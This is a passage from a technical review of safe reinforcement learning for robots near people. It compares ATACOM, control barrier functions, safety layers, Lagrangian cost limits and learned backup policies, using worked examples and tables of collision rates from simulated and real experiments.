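$$a = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,\alpha + \frac{1}{1+s^2}\,v.$$

Far from the person, $s$ is large and the robot follows the policy. Close to the margin, the person's velocity mostly determines the robot's action. If $\beta = 10$ per metre, the gap is 10 cm, the policy outputs an advance of 1 m/s and the person approaches at 1 m/s, then $s = 1$ and $a = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the robot stands still. When the gap is zero, $s = 0$ and $a = -1$, so the robot has to retreat as fast as the person advances.

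If both keep going, the gap shrinks to 4.1 cm after 0.1 seconds and 1.0 cm after 0.5 seconds. It never reaches zero, because the closing speed is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

#### If the robot can't retreat fast enough

If the robot's speed is limited to 0.5 m/s, it cannot retreat as fast as the formula requires once the gap is below 5.8 cm. The gap then closes at 0.5 m/s, so the person crosses the margin after about 0.12 seconds and, if the margin is 10 cm, reaches the robot 0.2 seconds later. A robot with its back to a wall, or with a joint at the end of its range, fails in the same way.

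The retreat still halves the contact speed compared with standing still. But the robot is moving when contact occurs, so it doesn't satisfy passive safety either. ATACOM aims for a stronger guarantee than the shield, and that guarantee depends on the robot being able to get away.

#### If the velocity is wrong

If the controller assumes the person is standing still, $v$ drops out of the formula. The robot then stops when the gap reaches zero, and the person walks into the margin at 1 m/s.

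The correction causes a different problem when the person moves away. If they do so at 1 m/s from a gap of 10 cm and the policy's action would keep the robot still, the formula gives $a = 0.5$, so the robot follows them. Liu and colleagues (2024) solve this by cancelling the drift only when it pushes towards the limit.

### How early the robot reacts

The exponential slack restricts the robot even when the person is far away. At a gap of 50 cm, the robot still carries out only 96% of what the policy wants, and at 20 cm only 80%. The cup robot's developers therefore introduced a slack function that they call *SoftCorner*:

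$$c - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1 - e^{\beta\mu}\big) = 0, \qquad \mu < 0.$$

Their paper prints a plus sign in front of the second term. The logarithm is always negative here, so a plus sign would force $c$ to be positive and every permitted state to be unsafe. With the minus sign, the slope is

$$s = e^{\beta g} - 1.$$

This is almost the same as $\beta g$ when the gap is tiny but grows much faster with distance. At 20 cm, the robot now carries out 98% of the policy's choice, and at 50 cm practically all of it. The 2024 paper uses the same slope but calls it "exponential" and the earlier one "linear".

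The parameter $\beta$ sets how early the restriction begins. A low value makes the robot cautious from far away, and a high value lets it work normally until it is close. But with a high value, the permitted velocity changes so quickly near the limit that the controller has to run faster. In the one-dimensional example with the first slack function, a 30 Hz controller can overshoot the margin once $\beta$ exceeds 30 per metre. For example, at $\beta = 40$ per metre, a 3.3 cm gap would shrink by 4.3 cm in a single step.

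### What the theory proves

The main theorem of the 2024 paper concerns how far the robot is from the manifold. The errors $e$ are the left-hand sides of the constraint equations, which should all be zero. The controller's correction term makes the errors obey $\dot e = -\lambda e$, so they decay exponentially. At $\lambda = 10$ per second, a 2 cm intrusion into the margin shrinks to about 0.7 cm within 0.1 seconds. If the errors start at zero, they stay at zero.

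The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The state of the robot and its surroundings stays within a bounded region.
- The constraint functions have continuous derivatives.
- At least one safe state exists.
- The robot's commands can influence every constraint that has reached its limit independently of the others. The number of constraints at their limits therefore can't exceed the number of commands.
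- At every moment, some command within the motors' limits satisfies the equation.

The last assumption is difficult to meet near people, and it failed for the robot limited to 0.5 m/s. Liu and colleagues write that designers can meet it only by choosing the constraints carefully, and that accounting for the motors' limits is still an open problem. The proof therefore shows that the controller will find the right movement if the cup robot is capable of it, but not that the robot can always avoid a person.

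The theorem is about smooth control, but a learning policy explores by drawing a new random action at every step. To extend the proof to this case, the paper treats each action as a switch to a new system. The result still holds if every action lasts for some minimum time.

The paper also shows that if model errors change the constraint value by at most $\omega$ per second, the violation stays below about $\omega/\lambda$. For example, if camera jitter makes the controller underestimate the person's speed by 0.3 m/s and $\lambda = 10$ per second, the person can intrude up to 3 cm into the margin. A designer could widen the margin by that amount. This bound also assumes that the robot can carry out the correction. In simulated air hockey, a controller that overestimated the robot's top speed issued commands that the motors could not fully carry out, and violations increased.

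The proof is also in continuous time, while real controllers work in discrete steps. Even with a correct model, the simulated arm violated a constraint in 0.1% of its training episodes. According to the paper, the main causes were the 50 Hz control rate and the tracking error.

### Control barrier functions and correction layers

A *control barrier function* is a more widely used way to restrict actions. It is a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, here the gap $g$, together with a limit on how quickly it may fall:

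$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h.$$

With $\kappa = 10$ per second, a gap of 10 cm may close at up to 1 m/s and a gap of 1 cm at up to 0.1 m/s. The controller then looks for the command closest to the one that the policy wants, $a_\pi$:

$$\min_a \lVert a - a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i \ge -\kappa h_i \;\text{ for every constraint } i.$$

This is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Cai and colleagues' humanoid, for example, uses barrier functions for the distances between its capsules and those of a person.

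A *safety layer*, such as the one that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018, also looks for the closest permitted command. But it requires only that the constraint still holds after the next step, using a linear approximation:

$$\min_a \lVert a - a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i + \Delta t\,\dot c_i \le 0 \;\text{ for every constraint } i.$$

In the one-dimensional example, this is a barrier function with $\kappa = 1/\Delta t$, or 30 per second for a 30 Hz controller. The robot's velocity has an upper limit of $v + \kappa g$ in both cases. When the policy wants 1 m/s and the person approaches at 1 m/s, the methods command these velocities:

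| Gap | ATACOM, exponential slack | ATACOM, SoftCorner | Barrier function, $\kappa = 10$ | Safety layer, 30 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.92 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.60 m/s | 0.95 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 5 cm | −0.60 m/s | −0.41 m/s | −0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0 cm | −1.00 m/s | −1.00 m/s | −1.00 m/s | −1.00 m/s |

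All of them require the same retreat at the margin, so a robot that can't retreat at 1 m/s fails with any of them. They differ in how much warning the robot gets. The safety layer does nothing at 10 cm, commands a stop one step later, and commands a full retreat one step after that. Each change of 1 m/s within a thirtieth of a second is an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity. Liu and colleagues found that a safety layer performed much worse when a wheeled robot had to avoid another moving robot than in tasks with a fixed table or shelf. They attribute this to the larger margin it needs around moving obstacles, which restricts the task.

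ATACOM and the barrier function are much more alike, and the 2024 paper shows that their conditions have nearly the same form. ATACOM has the practical advantage of computing the command with an explicit formula. A learning algorithm often must calculate how a small change in the policy's output changes the robot's actual movement. It can do this by differentiating the formula, whereas differentiating through a quadratic programme requires special software.

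The same paper compared them on a simulated drone that had to follow a target without leaving a box. ATACOM was safer and coped better with disturbances. It also computed commands faster, but this saved only about seven minutes in five hours of training. ATACOM's developers tested only one task, and a barrier function with a lower $\kappa$ intervenes earlier, so the result doesn't show which method is safer in general.

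#### Letting the robot leave

One advantage of barrier functions over ATACOM is that they never slow down a robot that is moving away from the person. If the person stands still and the policy commands a retreat at 1 m/s, ATACOM with the exponential slack reduces the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s at a gap of 10 cm and to 1 cm/s at a gap of 1 cm. This does not directly hurt anyone, but it keeps the robot longer where it has the least room for error.

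Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, ATACOM-DC, first cancels the drift and then checks whether the policy's action would bring the robot closer to each constraint's limit. If it wouldn't, the controller ignores that constraint when it reshapes the action. In the example, the robot retreats at the full 1 m/s. With a perfect model, the guarantee stays the same, because the change affects only movements away from the limit.

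They tested it on simulated air hockey with three-joint and seven-joint arms, and on a drone that followed a moving target around an obstacle. In every task, the robot learned faster than with the original method and generally performed better at the end. Violations were close to zero with both methods, and mostly lower or about the same with the new one, except early in training, when the robot moved more freely. The seven-joint arm's faster strokes also caused small violations, because the controller's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

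None of these tests involved a person. Escaping faster should help near people too, but a moving person makes the drift harder to estimate.

### Robots that need time to brake

The one-dimensional example assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. A real arm can't, so a constraint on distance alone may take effect too late. ATACOM's equation also fails for such an arm. An acceleration command doesn't change the distance immediately, so it has no influence on the constraint, which violates the fourth assumption in the list above.

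The 2021 paper already contains a remedy. It replaces the constraint with

$$c + K\dot c \le 0,$$

where $K$ is a time. In the example, this limits the closing speed to $g/K$. With $K = 0.5$ seconds, a robot may approach a motionless person at 1 m/s from 50 cm away, and it then has to slow down at no more than 2 m/s². A robot that braked at a constant 2 m/s² would need only 25 cm, so the simple rule costs some space. It costs much more when the person moves. If someone approaches at 2 m/s, the robot can't even stand still unless the gap is at least 1 m.

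Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* how much ATACOM depends on the choice of constraint. They trained a simulated three-joint arm, controlled by acceleration, to play air hockey. ATACOM kept violations low with a constraint that the arm could keep satisfying once it had met it. With a poorly designed constraint that lacked this property, ATACOM did about as badly as a learner with no safety method, even though its formula was working correctly.

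#### Learning the constraint

Someone has to derive such a constraint by hand, and this is often difficult. In his thesis, Günster (2024) points out in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot may have to start evading long before it reaches the limit. The method he developed with his colleagues, D-ATACOM, learns a constraint that accounts for this. It estimates the total future violation from a state,

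$$V(q, x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max(c_t, 0)\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is the constraint value $t$ steps later if the robot follows its current policy. Take the arm from an earlier example, 12 cm from someone's shoulder and approaching at 1 m/s, with a margin of 10 cm. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 cm to stop and will intrude 8 cm into the margin. Over the next six steps at 30 Hz, the discounted violations already add up to about 0.3 m, so $V$ shows the danger in advance.

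A neural network learns $V$ from experience, so the estimate is uncertain. D-ATACOM therefore learns a mean and a standard deviation, and limits the average of the worst outcomes. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 10% is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. With a mean of 0.02 m and a standard deviation of 0.05 m, this average is 0.11 m. A limit of 0.05 m would therefore rule out the state, even though its mean is below the limit. The method raises or lowers the limit after each episode, depending on whether the actual violations stayed within a chosen budget. ATACOM then uses the learned function in place of the distance constraint.

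As the robot gets safer, it commits fewer violations, and older ones drop out of its memory. This could make it overconfident, much like the Pong agent that forgot how bad its mistakes were. D-ATACOM stores the robot's violations in a separate memory and includes some of them in every update.

In one simulated test, a wheeled robot had to get past another robot that was waving its arm. The learner received the position of the arm's tip but not its joint angles. D-ATACOM was safer and more successful than the other methods and was the only one that learned to actively evade. In air hockey, it was safer than the other learning methods but learned more slowly and ended with a more cautious shot.

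Learning the constraint weakens the guarantee. The robot has to enter unsafe states to learn which ones are unsafe, and Günster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training on a physical robot difficult. The learned constraint also holds only for the current policy and can be poor in states that the policy rarely visits. So D-ATACOM can make a policy safer in simulation, but a robot using it near a person would still need a separate safety function that doesn't depend on learning.

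If a robot can change its velocity almost instantly, it may not need to estimate future safety violations. Magliano and colleagues tried learning only the immediate constraint for a velocity-controlled air hockey arm. At first this increased violations. After they fixed the safety limit in advance and removed an initial phase of unrestricted movement, the method learned faster and more safely than the versions that estimated future violations.

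### When no action satisfies every constraint

A robot between a person and a shelf may have nowhere to go. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a simulated robot that had to cross an area with moving obstacles. It followed a simple hand-written policy that headed straight for the target. With ten obstacles circling in a fixed pattern, it reached the target without a collision in these shares of 1,000 episodes:

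| Obstacles' top speed relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Velocities ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The first row shows how important it is to include the obstacle's velocity in the equation. In the other two rows, the robot failed even with perfect information. At equal speeds, it collided when several constraints reached their limits at once and no action could satisfy them all. Faster obstacles could also outrun it. People's hands can move faster than many robots, including Svarny and colleagues' arm.

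When the constraints conflict, the quadratic programme of a barrier function has no solution. The software reports a failure, and the designer must have decided beforehand what the robot does next. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it replaces the guarantee that the robot keeps its distance with passive safety, and the robot may need time to stop. The designer can also let the programme violate constraints for a penalty. The robot then always gets a command, and the sizes of the penalties determine which constraint is violated.

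ATACOM always produces a command, because its pseudoinverse gives the compromise with the smallest squared error when the constraints conflict. Suppose the robot in the one-dimensional example has a person in front and a shelf behind, and has used up its gap to both. The person approaches at 1 m/s, so their constraint requires $a \le -1$, while the shelf's requires $a \ge 0$. ATACOM outputs $a = -0.5$, so the robot backs towards the shelf at 0.5 m/s while the person gains on it at the same speed. If both margins are 10 cm, the robot hits both the shelf and the person after about 0.2 seconds.

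This compromise gives a bump against the shelf the same weight as a collision with the person. A designer could give the person's constraint more weight, but the robot would then hit the shelf sooner and harder, and someone's hand might be in between. Günster and colleagues leave open how to resolve such conflicts.

Avoiding the conflict would be better, but ordinary ATACOM can't do this on its own. It accounts for only the current step, so the robot can end up surrounded, like the prey that evade each predator. The policy above ATACOM can learn to keep an escape route open, but the 2024 theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

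## Learned evasion and collision-risk estimates

A robot can also learn to avoid getting trapped by training among moving people in simulation. With enough training, it can learn when to start backing away, and a neural network can learn to estimate how likely a collision is. These methods have no proof of safety, so the evidence for them is how often the robot collides in experiments.

### Putting a price on collisions

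The most common approach limits the expected total cost, as defined in the first section. The learning algorithm usually enforces the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a price per unit of cost that it adjusts during training. In the notation of *CSPO* (2026), with $b$ as the budget, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

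$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\big).$$

The collision penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

However, $\lambda$ rises only after collisions have happened. Suppose a shortcut past someone's elbow gains 10 points of reward and causes a collision, with a cost of 1, in 5% of episodes. The shortcut is worth taking until $\lambda$ exceeds $10/0.05 = 200$. With $b = 0.01$ and $\eta = 100$, each round adds $100 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 4$ to $\lambda$, so the robot keeps taking the shortcut for 50 rounds. With 100 episodes per round, it causes 250 collisions in that time. Once the robot gives up the shortcut, $\lambda$ falls by 1 per round until the shortcut is worth taking again. In the long run, the robot takes it in one round out of five and hits the person in 1%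 of episodes, which is the budget.

A real policy also takes time to respond to a change in the penalty, which makes the swings larger. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the penalty is first too weak and then far too strong, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. A common remedy also adjusts the penalty according to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing. This dampens the swings but adds more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings further, though so far only in simulation.

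In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a six-joint arm with cost limits on collisions, tools coming too close to an obstacle, and excessive gripper or joint speed. An ordinary controller normally refines the policy's output for precision. A separate network, the *safety critic*, estimates the discounted probability of a future collision. When the estimate exceeds 0.8, the policy takes direct control to evade. The discounting delays this switch. At 50 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, even a certain collision would push the estimate above 0.8 only about 0.44 seconds before impact.

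In simulation, the gripper moved at 0.25 m/s while an obstacle came towards it. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it collided in 6% of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 m/s and in 36% at 0.4 m/s, a quarter of walking speed. A classical method that pushes the arm away from obstacles did about as well with a learned distance field (8% and 38%) and better when it knew the obstacle's exact position (2% and 18%). In this test, better perception would have helped more than a learned policy.

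### A policy trained only to evade

With cost limits, a single policy has to learn both its task and how to avoid collisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) train two policies instead. They first train a *backup policy* only to avoid collisions. They then train a second policy on the task, and the backup policy takes over when there is a risk of collision.

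Every 0.1 seconds, either policy chooses an acceleration for each joint from a range that keeps the joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The backup policy's reward increases with the robot's distance from moving obstacles and the table, and with the distance between its own links, up to a threshold. The reward also includes a bonus for completing a two-second episode without a collision.

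Kiemel and colleagues trained backup policies in three simulated environments:

- In the *space* environment, a space station and an asteroid circle the robot on fixed orbits.
- In the *ball* environment, balls fly towards the robot one after another from random directions.
- In the *human* environment, a person moves their hand to random points and ignores the robot. The robot receives the current motion of the person's arms but not the target point.

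Training raised the share of collision-free episodes from 51% to 94% in the human environment. The share reached 91% in the space and ball environments. Some random starting states make a collision unavoidable. When the robot survived the first two seconds, the backup policy alone avoided collisions for more than 40,000 seconds (11 hours) on average in the human and space environments, because the robot could retreat to a place that no obstacle reached. The ball environment has no such place, and the robot collided after 85 seconds on average.

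#### Checking that an escape remains

Before the robot executes an action from the task policy, a physics simulator runs that action followed by, say, two seconds of the backup policy. If this *rollout* contains no collision, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action, which was already part of the last collision-free rollout. Thumm and Althoff's shield works the same way but brakes instead of evading. It also accounts for every movement the person could make below a set speed, while the rollout tests only one.

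Kiemel and colleagues identify three causes of collisions despite this check:

1. The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can't escape.
2. The rollout is too short, so the collision comes just after it ends.
3. The obstacles move randomly, so they do something different from what they did in the rollout.

To separate these causes, they had the task policy choose random actions and started the robot only in states with a safe escape, which rules out the first cause. They also ran versions in which the simulator knew the obstacles' future movements, which rules out the third. These are the average times until a collision:

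| Protection | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Braking as the backup | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Evasion, 0.5 s rollout | 170 s | 64 s | 63 s |
| Evasion, 2 s rollout | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Evasion, 3 s rollout | over 2,000 s | 116 s | 65 s |
| Evasion, 2 s rollout, future known | over 2,000 s | 165 s | over 2,000 s |

In the human environment, nearly all the remaining collisions came from not knowing where the hand would go. Looking further ahead didn't help, because a single simulated future becomes less informative the further it extends. In the ball environment, knowing the future made little difference with a two-second rollout, which suggests that the rollout was too short.

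Evasion avoided collisions for longer than braking in every environment. But the times count every collision, including those with a robot that has already stopped. A verified stop's guarantee permits such contact, so the table doesn't show that evasion is better than a verified stop.

### Replacing the rollout with a risk network

If a person's hand could go to ten equally likely places and one of them makes a collision unavoidable, a check that uses a single rollout will accept the action nine times out of ten. A network trained on many such rollouts can learn to output a risk of about 0.1, and the robot can reject any action whose estimated risk is above a chosen threshold. The network is also much faster. In the human environment, a two-second rollout took almost five times as long to compute as the robot had between decisions, while the network-based method needed less than a fifth of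 that time.

For the training data, Kiemel and colleagues placed the robot in random states, applied a random action, and ran the backup policy for two seconds. They labelled each case 1 if a collision occurred and 0 otherwise. They compared four ways to estimate the risk:

- from the current state and the proposed action;
- from the current state alone, which tends to trigger the backup policy too late;
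- from the robot's next state, assuming that the obstacles stay where they are;
- from the robot's next state and a forecast of where the obstacles will be.

When task actions were random, the version with the forecast went longest without a collision for any given share of replaced actions. However, the experiments assumed that the obstacles' next state can be forecast.

Kiemel and colleagues then trained policies to reach for target points, using either the proposed action or the forecast to estimate risk. They set the risk threshold so that the backup policy replaced a chosen share of actions at the start of training. Converted from average times, these are the collision rates of the trained policies:

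| Environment | Actions replaced at the start | Collisions per hour, action / forecast | Targets per second, action / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 14.0% | 9 / 4 | 1.01 / 0.94 |
| Space | 16.5% | 8 / 2 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Ball | 15.0% | 52 / 52 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Ball | 30.0% | 40 / 43 | 0.52 / 0.51 |
| Human | 6.5% | 38 / 32 | 0.79 / 0.70 |
| Human | 7.5% | 19 / 26 | 0.49 / 0.63 |

Random actions without protection caused between 1,000 and 1,400 collisions an hour, so the method prevents most of them. A lower threshold generally makes the robot safer but less productive. In the human environment with action-based estimates, lowering the threshold halved the collisions and cut the number of targets reached by 38%.

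Even so, 19 collisions an hour is a very poor result for a robot beside a person. The performance level that collaborative applications usually aim for allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a rate almost 20 million times lower. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of these collisions might be harmless and some may involve only the table or the robot itself.

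The collision rate also depends heavily on the task. In a second task, the robot used the same backup policies and action-based risk estimates while shooting balls into hoops that moved around it. In the human environment, it scored 1.19 hoops a second and went more than 20,000 seconds on average without a collision, over a hundred times longer than in the reaching task. This is probably because it could shoot from a distance, whereas reaching targets drew it towards the person's hands.

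Kiemel and colleagues also compared their method with a quadratic programme that restricts the robot's motion near obstacles. In a simplified space environment, the trained policy collided half as often and reached more targets when it used the risk network instead of the quadratic programme.

The real-robot test ran the reaching task in the space environment on a KUKA iiwa arm. It assumed that the space station and asteroid moved exactly as in training. The test showed that the arm can follow the planned motions in real time, but it didn't include a person or camera errors.

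#### Similar designs in 2026

*DUGM-R* (2026) divides the work in much the same way for a mobile robot. Its recovery policy learns to move towards states that a fixed risk network rates as safer. Reducing risk alone could leave the robot where it can't finish its task, so the recovery policy is also rewarded for the task's outcome. Kiemel's backup policy has no task reward, so it can be reused for other tasks.

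*CoFreeVLA* (2026) uses a risk network to keep a two-armed robot from hitting itself. It blocks risky motions and can also slow the robot in proportion to the predicted risk. For example, with a blocking threshold of 0.5, a risk of 0.2 would reduce the speed to 60%. Slowing the robot is gentler than switching abruptly between two policies, but a slower robot may also take longer to move out of a person's way.

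### Learning to touch people gently

Zanella and colleagues point out that evasion doesn't help when the task requires contact. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained an arm to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The policy takes as input the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and outputs a small movement of the gripper.

When the gripper touches the hand with a force $F_N$, the reward includes

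$$w_s\,(F_\tau - F_N),$$

where $F_\tau = 50$ N is the assumed limit for discomfort. The paper prints separate formulas for forces above and below the limit, but they simplify to the same expression. This means that 50 N has no special status during training. With the final weight $w_s = 2$ and a bonus of 500 for reaching the object, contact at 10 N earns 580 points and contact at 60 N earns 480. Hitting the hand too hard is still far better than never reaching it. Other terms encourage smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand.

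The force term nevertheless had a large effect in simulation. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13%, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. Mulkana and colleagues also compared the full version with two methods that limit the expected cost:

| Method | Success | Average force | Episodes above 50 N |
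|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 N | 0.2% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 33.3% | 6.1 N | 2.4% |
| Learning with a multiplier | 55.6% | 14.8 N | 0.2% |

The method with the lowest average force had the most violations, with seven, while ContactRL and the multiplier method had one each. The violation rates are therefore based on very few events. ContactRL was better at the task than the multiplier method, but these results don't show that it was safer.

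#### The energy filter

On the real robot, a filter smooths the policy's commands and limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. For an assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this limits the speed to 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it without changing the direction.

Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy limit also keeps the force below 50 N, but this requires an assumption about stiffness. In the spring model from the section on injury measurements, a 0.30-joule impact against a hand that can't move away stays below 50 N only if the stiffness is at most about 4,200 N/m. At 25,000 N/m, the value used in that section for the chest, the force would be 122 N. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise states that predicting the load requires a model of the robot's mechanics, its controller and how the contact develops.

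The arm's kinetic energy also depends on its assumed mass. If the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kg, as one of Thumm and colleagues' robots did, it would carry 1.4 joules at 0.80 m/s. The filter limits only movement, not how hard a stationary gripper can press.

#### The measured forces

Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects. The force stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them, and most peaks were under 3 N. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces.

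These forces are low, but the experiment doesn't show why. Mulkana and colleagues didn't test the unfiltered policy on people. They also asked participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. The robot needed this help because only half of its reaches in a separate test ended within 1 cm of the target.

In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied longer contact, using a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's moving arm. The robot first learned in simulation with motionless arms, because simulators handle cloth on moving limbs badly. The researchers then improved the policy using only recordings of 192 dressing trials with eight people, so the robot didn't have to try out random actions on anyone during this step.

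The reward for this second step includes a force penalty proportional to

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{8\text{ N}}\right)^{2}.$$

The force penalty stops growing at 8 N, so the policy is penalized equally for 9 N and 90 N. A separate rule therefore had to end a trial if the force exceeded 18 N. In 168 trials with twelve new participants, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average, but only 60% when people lowered their arm. Hao and colleagues suggest that coverage fell because the garment hid the arm from the camera and people pulled harder than in the training data.

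Such trials have no agreed force limit. *Dressing in Motion* (2026), a dressing study whose robot policy wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, set its limit at 120 N, more than six times as high.

Training for contact also needs a realistic simulated body. ContactRL represents the hand as a flat, half-kilogram plate. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) gives a humanoid robot a simulated partner whose body pushes back, and rewards forces in a comfortable range. But according to *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), existing systems don't combine a soft, passively responding human body with calibrated contact forces.

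Inaccurate simulation can also trigger a robot's safeguards. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a robot learned in simulation to move a human from a bed to a wheelchair. The real robot often made safety stops while lowering the body into the chair because several joints were close to their limits.

### Does learning avoid the need for a model?

Kiemel and colleagues say their backup policy has the advantage of not needing a differentiable model of the dynamics. This helps little for an arm in free space, because engineers know its dynamics well. People are much harder to model, and a robot that learns to evade them in simulation needs a simulated person to train with.

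Model-based planners can evade people too. *COSMIK-MPPI* (2026) plans with a model of the arm and treats any constraint violation as the end of a candidate motion. It computes a new plan in 22 milliseconds without explicitly predicting how people will move. The researchers report that a real arm using this method and ordinary markerless motion tracking worked safely around people.

The case for learning is stronger in contact tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations of motion change abruptly between free movement, impact and sliding. A single barrier function often stops being valid at these transitions.

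The case for learned evasion is also strong when stopping doesn't help, as with a humanoid that has to keep its balance. In *BARE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to move only the threatened part of its body, which can take less time and space than moving the whole robot. The robot in *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) steps or ducks to avoid balls, though it relies on motion capture to locate them. Both studies are about protecting the robot from fast objects, but a humanoid next to a person would also have to avoid dodging into that person.

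### Unseen situations

The main objection to learned evasion is that the robot's behavior is unpredictable in situations unlike its training. The simulated person in the human environment only moves their hands to random points. If a real person bends down to pick up a dropped screw, the risk network still outputs a number between 0 and 1, but nothing ensures that the number reflects the actual risk of collision. Even in familiar situations, an output of 0.05 can't be read as a 5% chance of collision until someone has calibrated the network's outputs on separate data.

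Learned behaviour can transfer better than this suggests. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-joint arm only with stationary objects, and the real arm also avoided moving ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show when transfer will fail.

Results can also differ between training runs of the same method. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports 30 training runs of a baseline policy, each with a different random seed. In 21 runs, collisions in the tests fell to zero and stayed there, but in the other nine the robot was still colliding at the end of training. With an additional reward for keeping away from obstacles, all 30 runs reached zero collisions. A retrained policy therefore needs its own safety test, even if an earlier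 version passed.

A network can also estimate how unreliable its prediction is. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) predicts a range of outcomes and uses their average as the risk and their spread as the uncertainty. The robot moves away when the risk is high and looks for a better view when the uncertainty is high. This should help when a box hides someone's hand. It may not help in an entirely new situation, because the network learned the spread from the same training data and can produce a small spread even when its risk estimate is wrong.

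Designers can limit the damage from such errors by adding a separate safety filter that can override the learned evasion. With a verified stop as the filter, the robot could step aside early and would brake only when any further delay would leave it unable to stop before contact. Where stopping doesn't help, the robot has only the learned evasion to rely on. *SAGE* (2026) tested a related combination in simulation, with a barrier function as the filter. Adding the filter to a learned policy reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps, but task success fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. With a training method designed to work with the filter, success rose to 71.0% and collisions fell to 0.5 per thousand steps.

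## Collisions counted while robots learn in simulation

In a simulator, a robot can hit a person thousands of times without injuring anyone, so researchers can let it learn with and without a safeguard and count the collisions. Thumm and Althoff did this for their braking shield. Liu and colleagues counted the cup robot's collisions while ATACOM restricted its movements.

### A shielded arm beside one recorded person

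All the human movement in Thumm and Althoff's 6,000 training episodes came from a single recording of the person with the wrench. To keep the policy from memorising it, they shifted the person's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and varied the start time by up to a second.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a random position. Without the shield, it hit the person while moving (a safety-critical collision) in about 20% of episodes, compared with none with the shield. The unshielded arm had about 1,200 of these collisions in at most 33 hours of simulated time, or at least 36 an hour.

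Both versions reached their goal about 65% of the time by the end of training, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. With the shield, 25% of episodes ran out of time, and in roughly 10% the person walked into the stopped arm. Thumm and Althoff found that the person was blocking the way to most of the goals in the unsuccessful episodes. A success rate of 65% may therefore be close to the best a safe policy could achieve in this task.

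In the second task, the shortest path to the goal led through the person, so the arm had to go around them or wait. The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and about a quarter of episodes during the second half, and it never learned to go around them. The shielded arm learned to go around the person, again without a safety-critical collision.

The shield probably helped the arm learn because a collision ends the episode. An unshielded arm that keeps crashing rarely gets past the person, whereas the shield makes the arm stop and wait before carrying on. The learning algorithm increases this difference because it uses *hindsight experience replay*, which stores extra copies of each step with the goal changed to a position the arm reached later in the same episode. This lets the arm learn from failed attempts, but an episode that ends in a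 crash contains only positions on the near side of the person.

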